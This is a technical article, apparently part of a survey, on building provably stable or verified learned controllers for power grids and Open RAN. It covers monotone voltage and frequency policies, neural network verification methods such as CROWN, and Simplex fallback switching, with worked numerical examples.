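For some voltage and frequency problems, engineers can restrict training to a family of provably stable policies, rather than use a shield to check each action a policy proposes. Any policy that training produces is then stable, and the controller needs no simulation at run time. This suits the inverters of solar plants and batteries, which can adjust their power many times a second. Most distribution grids have no real-time communication, according to *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021), so each inverter must act on its own measurements. In UC San Diego's *Stability-constrained Learning* project, control theory determines the controller's structure, and learning searches for the best controller with that structure.

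### One bus

A controlled system is stable if it settles back at its target after a disturbance and if small disturbances cause only small deviations on the way. Take a single bus with one inverter, and measure voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, so that the target is 1:

v = v₀ + xq

Here v₀ is the voltage without the inverter, q is the reactive power the inverter supplies, and x is the change in voltage per unit of reactive power. In each step the inverter measures v and corrects q in proportion to the error:

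q ← q − k(v − 1)

The number k is the gain. Write e for the error v − 1. Changing q by −ke changes the voltage by −xke, so the next error is

e_next = (1 − kx)e

The error dies out only if 1 − kx lies between −1 and 1, which means that kx must lie between 0 and 2. With x = 0.1 and a voltage that starts 6% too high, different gains give:

| Gain k | Factor 1 − kx | Error after one, two and three steps |
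|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 3%, 1.5%, 0.75% |
| 10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −3%, 1.5%, −0.75% |
| 25 | −1.5 | −9%, 13.5%, −20.3% |

At k = 25 the controller itself makes the voltage error grow, turning a 6% overvoltage into a 9% undervoltage and then a 13.5% overvoltage. If the inverter had done nothing, the error would have stayed at 6%.

### Lyapunov functions

With one bus and a constant gain, a single multiplication settles the matter. For many buses and a neural network, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a number V computed from the state that works like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. (It has nothing to do with the value function of reinforcement learning, which has the same letter.) It has to satisfy:

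V = 0 at the target, V > 0 everywhere else, and V(next state) < V(present state) away from the target

For the single bus, V = e² works. Each step multiplies it by (1 − kx)², which is below 1 exactly when kx lies between 0 and 2. The method requires checking only one step, because if V falls in one step from every state, it keeps falling along every trajectory, including those nobody simulated.

The gain also doesn't have to be constant. If the inverter changes q by −g(e), where g is some curve, the error still shrinks as long as x·g(e)/e stays between 0 and 2. A neural network can therefore set the shape of the curve within those bounds.

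### Monotone policies for voltage

On a real feeder, reactive power at one bus also moves the voltage at others. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, describe this with the linear model v = v_env + Xq, in which v and q are now lists with one entry per bus, v_env collects the effects of demand and solar output, and the matrix X contains the effect of each bus on every other. Each inverter sets the rate of change of its own reactive power, uᵢ = gᵢ(vᵢ), from its own voltage alone. Their Lyapunov function is

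V = ½ uᵀXu

For a feeder without loops, X is positive definite, so V is positive unless every inverter is at rest. Differentiating V gives

dV/dt = Σ gᵢ′(vᵢ) · (dvᵢ/dt)²

where gᵢ′ is the slope of the policy at bus i. The squares can't be negative. If every slope is negative, V falls as long as voltages outside the acceptable range are moving. So it is enough that each policy is monotone, meaning that a higher voltage always leads to less reactive power. Inside the acceptable range, here within 5% of nominal, the policy does nothing. The proof doesn't use the values in X, which is convenient because utilities often don't know them exactly.

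That proof treats time as continuous, whereas an inverter acts in steps of length ΔT. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, derived the condition for this case:

−(2/ΔT) X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂v ≺ 0

(The sign ≺ is the matrix version of "less than".) For one bus and ΔT = 1, this is the familiar condition 0 < kx < 2. The upper bound is monotonicity, and the lower bound keeps the policy from reacting too steeply. Only the upper bound is built into their neural network. They argue that the lower bound is easy to meet because inverters sample thousands of times a second, and they checked it separately for each trained policy. On a 13-bus grid, it held as long as the controller acted more than 0.82 times a second. Their experiments ran at once a second, so the margin was small. Checking the lower bound also requires knowing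 X.

The network enforces monotonicity through its weights. It adds up pieces of the form max(z − c, 0), where z is the distance above the acceptable range. Each piece is zero up to its threshold c and then rises or falls in a straight line. The sum is therefore a chain of straight segments, and the slope of each segment is the sum of the weights of all the pieces active there. Suppose the segments start at 0, 0.02 and 0.05 and training has chosen slopes of 2, 5 and 1. The weights are then 2, 3 and −4. At z = 0.06 the output is

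2 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.04 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.20

Training adjusts the slopes instead of the weights and keeps every slope positive. The controller then applies the output with a minus sign. A second set of pieces handles low voltage. The policy stays monotone at every training step, so the guarantee also holds while it is still learning.

Both teams compared this design with a linear rule and with unconstrained DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard learning algorithm. In each test, they disturbed the voltage in 500 ways and counted the steps, up to about 100, until it recovered.

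| Test grid | Linear rule | Monotone policy | Unconstrained DDPG | Scenarios in which DDPG failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 buses, Southern California Edison | 48.4 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 30–40% |
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | about 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57% |

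The monotone policy recovered the voltage in every scenario. On their own, 500 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The result is stronger evidence here because the simulators used the full nonlinear power-flow equations, which the proof does not cover. On the smallest grid, the policy did slightly better than an optimiser that knew the linear model, and it computed each action in 0.37 milliseconds, compared with the optimiser's 450 milliseconds.

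Restricting the policy may make it slower. On the three-phase 13-bus grid, DDPG took an average of 5.4 steps in the scenarios it stabilised, compared with 14.6 for the monotone policy. But DDPG stabilised only a third of the scenarios, and these may have been the easy ones.

Feng and colleagues' guarantee covers only buses with a controller. On the 123-bus grid, 14 buses had one, so the proof does not cover the voltage most customers would receive.

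Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, relax the condition. Their controllers may also use voltages from neighbouring buses, over whatever communication links exist, and only have to be monotone collectively:

Σ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′))(vᵢ − vᵢ′) ≤ 0 for any two voltage profiles v and v′

Here φᵢ(v) is the reactive power that controller i aims for, within the inverter's limits. To build such functions they use input convex neural networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so it supplies a monotone function of several variables. In each step the inverter moves only a fraction ε of the way to its target, and the proof requires

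ε < min{1, 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²)}

where L is the steepest slope of φ and ‖X‖ the size of X. For the single bus with x = 0.1 and a slope of 25, ε must be below 2/7.25, or about 0.28. With ε = 0.25, each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.125, so the steep slope that was unstable before is now harmless. However, the resting point is no longer the nominal voltage. If the voltage without control is 1.07, it settles at 1.02.

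The team tested the design in a simulation of the university's campus microgrid, using recorded operating data, and found that communication between buses improved control. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) instead uses purely local controllers with learned gains.

### Monotone policies for frequency

The same kind of condition works for frequency, although the physics differs. For the generator or inverter at bus i, let ωᵢ be the deviation of its frequency from nominal and θᵢ its phase angle, which indicates how far its rotation is ahead of the others. The swing equation describes how they change:

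dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

M is the inertia of the rotating mass, p is generation minus demand at the bus, and D is the damping that generators and loads provide without the learned controller. The last term is the power flowing out over the lines. The learned controller chooses u, the amount by which an inverter reduces its output when the frequency is too high. A negative u adds power when the frequency is too low.

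The reason monotonicity helps is easiest to see for one generator with no lines and p = 0. Take its kinetic energy relative to the nominal frequency, V = ½Mω². Then

dV/dt = −Dω² − ω·u(ω)

If u is an increasing function with u(0) = 0, it always has the same sign as ω, so both terms reduce V. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) adds the energy stored in the lines and a small correction term to V, and proves the result for a whole grid. The condition is again that each controller is increasing in its own measurement, whatever the inertia of the generators or the layout of the grid.

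The proof requires the angles of connected buses to differ by less than 90 degrees. Cui and colleagues claim that the system converges from every starting point within this limit, but they prove only that V falls while the angles stay within it. If two neighbouring generators start with very different frequencies, their angles could drift more than 90 degrees apart before the frequencies converge.

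They tested the controller on a 39-bus model of the New England grid with ten generators, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. Compared with the best linear rule, it reduced a combined measure of the largest frequency deviation and control effort by about 11%. This is a modest improvement, and the linear rule is also monotone and engineers understand it well. A neural network trained without the constraint made the grid oscillate violently, even though its training loss had converged normally. The low loss didn't reveal the problem because each training run covered only two seconds and training can sample only a limited number of starting points.

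A stable grid can settle at a frequency other than 50 hertz. Suppose a grid loses 300 MW of generation. Its generators and loads respond with 500 MW per hertz, and learned controllers add 1,000 MW per hertz. The frequency settles 300/1,500 = 0.2 hertz too low. If the inverters that the learned controllers operate can supply only 100 MW, the generators and loads have to cover the other 200 MW, and the frequency settles 200/500 = 0.4 hertz too low. The grid is stable in both cases, and the slower restoration process has to bring the frequency back to 50 hertz.

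More recent papers change the training method or the stability condition. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) trains the network to imitate another controller instead of learning from rewards. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) relies on dissipativity, a condition on the energy a component takes in and gives out.

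### Control barrier functions

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mostly lists Lyapunov-based voltage controllers among the methods that enforce hard limits at every instant. But the voltage controllers above guarantee only that the voltage eventually returns to its range. On the 56-bus grid, this took 32 steps on average.

A control barrier function is the counterpart for staying within limits. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The controller may take only actions for which

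h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

with γ between 0 and 1. If h starts positive, it can never become negative, although it may approach zero. For an upper voltage limit of 1.05, h = 1.05 − v. At v = 1.03, h is 0.02, and with γ = 0.5 the next value must be at least 0.01, so the voltage may rise to 1.04 at most. If the sun could come out and raise the voltage by 0.015 in the same step, the inverter has to satisfy

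1.03 + 0.015 + 0.1Δq ≤ 1.04

so it must reduce its reactive power by at least 0.05. Software can enforce this as a shield does, by replacing an action that fails the test with the nearest one that passes.

Unlike the monotone policies, this calculation requires numerical values for x and the worst disturbance, and at least one available action must pass. Suppose the inverter can lower the voltage by only 0.01 per step while the sun raises it by 0.015 for up to three steps. The voltage then rises by 0.005 per step, so it must be at or below 1.035 before the sun comes out to stay within the limit. The set in which h is positive must therefore be a safe set, and finding one is as hard as before.

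In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) use a barrier-function approach for emergencies. The standard remedy in an emergency is to disconnect customers automatically, which usually cuts off far more load than necessary. They report that their approach restored the voltage safely in simulations of a 39-bus grid.

### What the proofs leave out

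Inverters can supply or absorb only a limited amount of reactive power, an effect called saturation. The voltage theorems of Shi and Feng and their colleagues assume that the response can grow without bound. If the voltage without control is 1.10 and an inverter with x = 0.1 can absorb at most 0.3 units, no policy can bring the voltage below 1.07. Yuan and colleagues include the limits in their proof, as do Cui and colleagues for frequency. But they prove only that the system settles, and it may do so outside the acceptable range.

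Delay narrows the range of stable gains. If the inverter on the single bus acts on a measurement that is one step old, the error follows

e(t + 1) = e(t) − kx·e(t − 1)

With a delayed measurement, the error dies out only if kx lies between 0 and 1, half the previous range. A gain of 15 halves the error at each step when the measurement is current, but with the delay it causes an oscillation that grows by about 22% per step. Feng and colleagues' condition accounts for the time between actions but not for old measurements. Two controllers on one bus have a similar effect because their gains add.

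None of these proofs limits the load on the lines, so a controller could overload a line while correcting the voltage. Active and reactive power both use line capacity, and the total load is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a line carries active power at 90% of its limit and voltage control adds reactive power at 50% of that limit, the load reaches √(0.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.03 times the limit.

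The voltage proofs also rest on a linear model that ignores losses in the lines. Yuan and colleagues note that stability in this model implies only local stability in the real grid, meaning that the grid recovers from sufficiently small disturbances. They leave the question of how small to future work. Tests by Feng and colleagues suggest that the range is useful, since their policy recovered from deviations of 5% to 15% on the nonlinear simulators. *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control* (2026) replaces the single linear model with a series of linear models fitted to data. *NEO-Grid* (2025) replaces the linear model with a neural network but keeps the gain limit derived from the linear model, and claims only that this limit promotes stability.

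## Proving properties of a neural network before it is used

The monotone voltage controllers are provably stable because engineers fixed the shape of the network before training it. Policies for switching, redispatch or slicing rarely have such a shape, but neural network verification can still prove a property of the finished network for every input in a stated range. The range might be every load on a grid between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and the property might be that the network's output never exceeds a limit by more than a computed amount:

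f(x) ≤ limit + ν for every x in X

Here f is the network, X the range of inputs and ν the worst violation. If ν is 0, the network respects the limit throughout the range. Verification can prove this even though the range contains infinitely many inputs, which is too many to test. This is possible because many networks consist of units that compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Such a unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function, and its extremes are easy to find.

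### A network with two units

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through a network one operation at a time. In the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

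The true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic overestimates it because it ignores that both units receive the same x. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first unit and x = 2 in the second.

Splitting the input range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, removes the error. Between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 1. Between 1 and 2, both units are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The network is linear on each piece, so these values give the exact output range, 0 to 1.

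If the limit were 1.5, the network would respect it, but interval arithmetic would fail to prove this because its bounds are too loose. Loose bounds can cause this kind of failure, but they never lead to the approval of a network that violates its limit.

### The exact method

The exact method describes each unit by linear constraints and one variable b that is either 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l (below 0) and u (above 0), the output y = ReLU(z) satisfies:

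y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

These constraints force y to be 0 when b = 0 and to equal z when b = 1. A solver then searches for the input that maximises the violation. In the example, the second unit has l = −1 and u = 1. When b = 0, x and the output can each be at most 1, and when b = 1, the output is exactly 1. If the limit were 0.8, the worst violation would be 0.2, and the solver would also return an input that causes it.

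These problems are mixed-integer linear programs. A network with 150 units has up to 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, on/off combinations. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but verification is NP-complete, so solving time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. Tight bounds l and u help shorten it, as does setting most of the network's weights to zero during training.

### Faster bounds

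CROWN, a faster method, encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. For the second unit in the example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which equals x/2. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. This gives

x − x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1)

The lower bound is 0, which is the true minimum. The upper bound is 2 with α = 0 and 1 with α = 1, and the true maximum is 1. A variant called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

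In larger networks, no choice of slopes closes the gap completely. β-CROWN then splits the problem at the points where units switch, as in the split at x = 1 (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, 2025). GenBaB extends the splitting to other functions, such as the products of voltage and current in power-flow equations. Splitting settles every question given enough computing time. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still valid but may be far too high.

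### The first guarantees in power systems

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) were, to their knowledge, the first to give formal guarantees for neural networks in power systems, in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They used networks that classify a grid's operating points as safe or unsafe, mostly by the N-1 criterion, and computed how far the inputs can move from a given point before the classification changes.

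One analysis of a nine-bus grid started from the point with the lowest generation and load. One network classified every point as safe until some input had moved by 32.7% of its range, but the true safe region ended at about 31.7%, so the network classified some unsafe points as safe. A proof of this kind establishes what the network will output, but checking whether that output is correct requires a separate calculation.

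Computing time was already a problem on a 162-bus grid, where the solver found no result within 50 minutes for a network with 400 units. Setting 80% of the weights to zero and retraining let the solver answer the same question in 22 seconds, without making the network less accurate.

The next application was optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking the grid's limits. Grid operators solve it repeatedly, and a neural network can predict the solution much faster than a solver can compute it. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) verified such networks for the DC version, a linear approximation that treats voltages as constant. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

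For a grid with 118 buses, they measured how far the predicted generator outputs would push line flows over their limits:

| Measure of line-flow violation, 118-bus grid | Violation |
|---|---|
| Average over the test cases | 1.35 MW |
| Worst of 100,000 sampled cases | 15.6 MW |
| Worst case from verification | 510.8 MW |

The worst case was 33 times as large as anything in the samples. On a 57-bus grid, however, verification found that no input in the range could overload a line. Verification took about five minutes per network on a laptop, averaged over all test grids. All values are averages over five trained networks.

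Sampling misses the worst cases because they occur when many loads are at the edges of their range at once. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the load range to between 68% and 92% for three of the grids, every worst-case figure fell to less than a fifth of its original value. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider range of loads than it will encounter in use.

However, a proof for the narrower range covers only about 10⁻²² of the original load combinations, because the 118-bus grid has 99 loads and each is limited to 60% of its original range (0.6⁹⁹ ≈ 10⁻²²). If loads varied independently and uniformly over their original ranges, at least one would almost always be outside the narrower range. Real loads tend to rise and fall together, but software still has to check at run time that every load is inside the range, because the proof doesn't hold outside it. The proof also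 covers only one arrangement of the grid. If a line trips, the same predictions produce different flows, so N-1 security would require a separate proof for each outage.

One shortcut also weakens the claim that the proof covers every input. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of each unit that was always on or always off in their samples, more than half of the total. If such a unit switches for an unsampled input, the solver excludes that input, and the true worst case could be higher than the reported one.

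### Worst cases in the training

Knowing that a network can overload a line by 510 MW doesn't repair it. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added the grid's equations to the training and obtained lower worst-case violations than with conventional networks. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* extended the approach to the full problem:

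minimise the cost of generation

subject to:

- at every bus, generation minus demand equals the power that flows into the grid
- every generator's active and reactive power, every voltage and every line current stays within its limits

The AC version includes voltages and reactive power. It is harder because power is the product of voltage and current, which makes the equations nonlinear.

Giraud and colleagues made the worst case part of what the network learns. Their networks receive the demand at every bus, again between 60% and 100% of nominal, and the best-suited design predicts the voltage at every bus. Formulas then give the currents, line flows and generator outputs. In each round of training, CROWN computes an upper bound on the worst violation of each limit, and the training minimises

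ordinary error + Λ × average of these bounds

where Λ sets the weight of the worst cases. Only CROWN without splitting is fast enough for this. After training, the team used the full method with splitting to find the smallest violation bound that it could prove. They did so by repeated halving. If the software proves that no violation exceeds 4, it next tries 2. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time there, it tries 3.

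The table gives the proven bounds first for networks with ordinary training, then for networks trained against the worst case. Voltages are multiples of the nominal voltage, and generator outputs are multiples of a base power, usually 100 MW.

| Grid | Generator output | Line current | Voltage | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 1.39 → 1.55 hours |
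| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 1.33 → 1.51 hours |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.94 → 7.95 hours |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 19.88 → 28.32 hours |

The trained networks are 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the conventional solver. On the 57-bus grid, the proof rules out line overloads in the predicted states.

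The other improvements are harder to interpret. A voltage that exceeds its limit by 53 times the nominal value suggests a loose bound, since the team stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds. The true worst case lies between the largest violation found in tests and the proven bound. For generator output on the 793-bus grid, it was between 0.75 and 3,820 before the new training and between 0.76 and 4.66 after it. The new training made the network much easier to verify, but these figures don't show how much safer it became. In the 5,000 test cases, the worst generator violation fell slightly on one grid and rose on the other three.

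The remaining violations are also too large for practical use. A voltage 0.35 above its limit would destroy equipment, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may have to come down further. They consider the generator violations less serious because software can cut a generator's setpoint back to its limit. But another generator then has to make up the difference, which changes the voltages and line flows, so the proof no longer applies to them.

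The proof also covers only the predicted state, which differs from the real one. The predicted voltages imply a demand at each bus, and on the 793-bus grid the implied active demand matched the real demand to only about 85% on average per bus. When the real demand differs from the implied demand, the real flows also differ from those covered by the proof.

In a second design, the neural network predicts generator setpoints, and a power-flow solver computes the remaining variables so that supply matches demand exactly. But the solver works by repeated approximation, so there is no explicit formula for CROWN to bound, and CROWN can't be used to verify the line flows.

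### When the output affects the next input

An optimal-power-flow network makes a single prediction for each demand, and its errors do not affect the next demand. A controller's action changes the state that the controller observes next, so its errors can build up. Suppose each action adds a deviation of at most δ, and the system multiplies any existing deviation by a factor a in each step. After n steps the deviation can be as large as

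δ(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose each control action adds an error of at most δ to the system's state, and the existing error is multiplied by a at each step. Starting from zero, the total error always stays below 2δ if a = 0.5, but it can reach about 16δ after ten steps if a = 1.1. A bound on the error of one action is therefore not enough to judge a controller.

Looseness in the bounds also builds up from step to step. For example, the single-bus inverter with a gain of 5 halves the voltage error in every step. If the error starts between −6% and 6%, the correction lies between −3% and 3%. Interval arithmetic treats the error and the correction as unrelated, so it puts the next error between −9% and 9%. After five steps it allows an error of 46%, although the true error is at most 0.2%. A verifier that worked this way would reject a stable controller.

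Engineers can avoid this by joining several copies of the network and the grid model into one large problem. For a controller with 150 units, that problem has 1,500 on-off variables over ten steps, and the result covers only those ten steps. Engineers can instead use induction, as in the shield's theorem. If they know a safe set, they can try to prove that the network's own actions never lead out of it, in which case the controller needs no shield. But the proof requires the network to choose correctly in every state, which trained networks rarely do.

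### Running the shield only where the proof fails

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies on each of two robot-navigation tasks. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe for every input. In the first task, the five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%, but verification found inputs for which each of the five would steer into an obstacle.

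One approach keeps the policy and runs a shield only where the policy might fail. Software first divides the input space into regions and uses random samples to estimate which are safe. A verifier called Marabou then checks each apparently safe region and reclassifies it as unsafe if it finds a counterexample. This can leave some 60,000 small unsafe regions, too many to look up quickly, so the software merges neighbouring ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which adds running time but does not reduce safety. At run time, the system runs the shield only if the current input lies in one of these regions.

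In the first task, running the policy with a shield that checked every action took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as running the policy alone. With the verified regions, the shield ran in 29% to 45% of steps, and computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the policy alone. Preparation took up to two and a half hours per policy, almost all of it for the proofs. In the second task, computing time fell from about 4.5 times that of the policy alone to between 1.5 and 3.6 times, but the team skipped the formal proofs to save time, so this result relies on sampling.

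Proving properties in advance would suit a transmission grid, where an N-1 shield might need 187 power-flow calculations to check one action. The number of inputs makes this difficult. Halving the range of each of 99 loads once would produce 2⁹⁹ regions, about 6 × 10²⁹. The software need not split every input, but nobody has shown that it can verify a grid controller with few enough splits to be practical.

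### A consistency check for Open RAN

Soundrarajan and colleagues argue that exact methods, such as mixed-integer programs and logic-based solvers, are too slow for mobile networks. These methods scale poorly, the complexity grows exponentially with the number of steps, and radio conditions keep changing. A check on the researchers' slice controller has to finish within the controller's 250-millisecond cycle.

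Their replacement is a set of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple comparisons. The trees use a user's bit rate, packet count and waiting data to infer which of the three slices the user belongs to. The operator already knows the correct slice, so it can tell when the inference is wrong. A wrong inference means the user's traffic no longer looks as it did in the training data, which may point to changed conditions, an error in learning or a conflict with another xApp.

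The trees identified the slice with an accuracy of 0.82 for a controller trained to maximise bit rates and 0.91 for one trained to keep queues short. The data came from an emulated city network. The 0.82 figure is partly based on synthetic data, because there were too few samples for the first controller and the team used a generative model to produce more. At that accuracy, an operator checking one user every 250 milliseconds would make about 62,000 wrong inferences a day.

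Soundrarajan and colleagues state that their method checks consistency but gives no formal guarantee. A controller that learned harmful behaviour in training would pass, because it would still match the training data. The trees also never test a safety limit, such as a maximum delay. They don't receive the controller's chosen allocation, so a bad one can show up only afterwards, in the users' measurements. High accuracy mainly shows that the three slices have recognisably different traffic.

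The argument about speed applies to checks at run time, whereas a proof before deployment can take hours. Some useful properties involve only the network's inputs and outputs, so proving them doesn't require a model of the radio channel. For example, an operator could try to prove that the controller never gives the low-delay slice fewer than 20 resource blocks while more than a certain amount of data is waiting there. The proof would have to include the second neural network that compresses the measurements before the controller receives them, and engineers would have to repeat it after every retraining.

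## Fallback controllers and the moment of switching

Neither a shield nor a proof covers every state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a system outside its safe set needs a separately defined fallback, such as a fixed action or the least risky action available. Engineers had a standard design for handing control to a simpler controller before deep learning existed.

### The Simplex architecture

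*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is about replacing factory control software while it is running. Companies kept outdated programs because a faulty update could stop production. Running three copies and taking a majority vote did not solve this problem. If engineers upgraded one copy, the other two outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, those two outvoted the old copy even when the new version had a bug.

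The Simplex architecture has three parts: an advanced controller that needs no verification, a simple controller that has been verified, and a decision module that switches between them. In a demonstration, audience members could insert bugs into a program that balanced a pendulum, and the simple controller kept the pendulum under control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same design to controllers based on deep learning.

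Sha and his co-authors divided the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The distance from operational to mishap states is the safety margin, and the fallback controller has to take over before the plant crosses it. For a version with three computers that monitor each other, they proved that a faulty controller is removed from control at most two sampling periods after its violation becomes detectable. With a sampling period of 100 milliseconds, the plant must therefore take at least 200 milliseconds to cross the margin.

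Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha adds that faults in the complex program must not be able to corrupt or delay the simple one.

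### The recoverable set and the switching condition

The recoverable set R contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits:

R = {s : if the fallback takes over in s, the system stays within its limits from then on}

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a vehicle whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. At 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so a state at that speed is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is more than 10 metres away. The set of recoverable states, R, is never larger than the largest safe set, because R includes only states that this fallback can keep safe, while the largest safe set includes every state that any sequence of available actions can keep safe.

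The decision module has to switch before the system leaves R, so it must count every delay. A measurement is already d_m old when it arrives, and the check takes d_c. If the module lets the learned controller continue, its next chance to intervene comes one control period T later, and the fallback's command then needs d_a to reach the equipment. The total is

D = d_m + d_c + T + d_a

The learned controller may continue only if every state the system could reach within D is inside the limits and every state it could be in at the end of D is in R.

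Suppose a voltage must stay below 1.05 times its nominal value and can rise by another 0.005 after the fallback takes over. R then ends at 1.045. If the delays are 40, 20 and 40 milliseconds and the period is 100 milliseconds, D is 200 milliseconds. A voltage that rises by at most 0.03 per second can gain 0.006 in that time, so the module has to switch at 1.039. An engineer who counted only the control period would set the threshold at 1.042. The learned controller would then stay in charge at 1.041, and the voltage could reach 1.047 before the fallback acted and 1.052 afterwards, which is above the limit.

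### A test on a microgrid

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) built such a module for a solar plant's inverter, whose voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. The fallback was droop control, a standard method in which an inverter adjusts its voltage and frequency in proportion to the power it delivers.

They first computed a barrier certificate h, a function that is positive only in states from which the droop controller keeps the voltage within its limits. The module switches if

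ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or x is too close to the edge of the permitted range

Here ĥ is the predicted value of h one control period ahead if the inverter executes the learned action u in state x, and λ is an upper bound on the prediction error. The condition has a second part because this bound is valid only inside the permitted range. Evaluating the condition takes little computation because the certificate is a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms.

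In 100 runs with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage, the module switched to the fallback controller after 127.4 steps on average. Without the module, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. The switch came about 9 milliseconds before a violation, which shows that the switching condition was not overcautious. Damare and colleagues also searched 100,000 starting states in each of three configurations for manipulated inputs that would mislead the learned controller. They found 8, 6 and 5 such inputs. All of them caused violations when the learned controller ran alone, but none did when the module was active.

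The learned controller ran on a computer off campus, and its commands took 4.34 milliseconds to return, longer than the control period of 3.2 milliseconds, so each command arrived one period late. This delay did not endanger the inverter, because the decision module and the droop controller ran inside the grid simulator and the module checked each late command against the current state. If the module had also been off campus, the same delay would have used up about half of the 9 milliseconds. The fallback and the decision module should therefore run beside the inverter or in the base station, where they still work if the connection to a central controller fails.

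The proof covers only the grid as it was modelled. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change the system so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. For example, in the single-bus inverter described earlier, with x = 0.1 and a gain of 12, each step multiplies the voltage error by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the error soon disappears. If one of two parallel lines trips and x doubles to 0.2, the factor becomes 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 and the error grows. Engineers therefore have to verify a fallback against the grid as it would be after each outage the fallback is meant to survive.

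### What can serve as a fallback

Grids and mobile networks already contain simple controllers that could take over.

| Fallback | States from which it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Droop control | Deviations small enough for the inverter's remaining power | Slower settling, and often a small lasting deviation |
| Rule-based voltage control with fixed curves, transformer taps and capacitors | Slow voltage changes, while reactive power is available | Higher losses and wear on switches |
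| Protection relays | Almost any state, including existing violations | Loss of the line, generator or customers they disconnect |
| Redispatch by an operator | Overloads that the line can tolerate for minutes | Payments to generators, and staff time |
| Default radio configuration | Traffic and queues within the range it was planned for | Idle capacity and higher energy use |
| Last verified radio configuration | Only the traffic and neighbouring settings its verification covered | Little while it applies, but it may be out of date |

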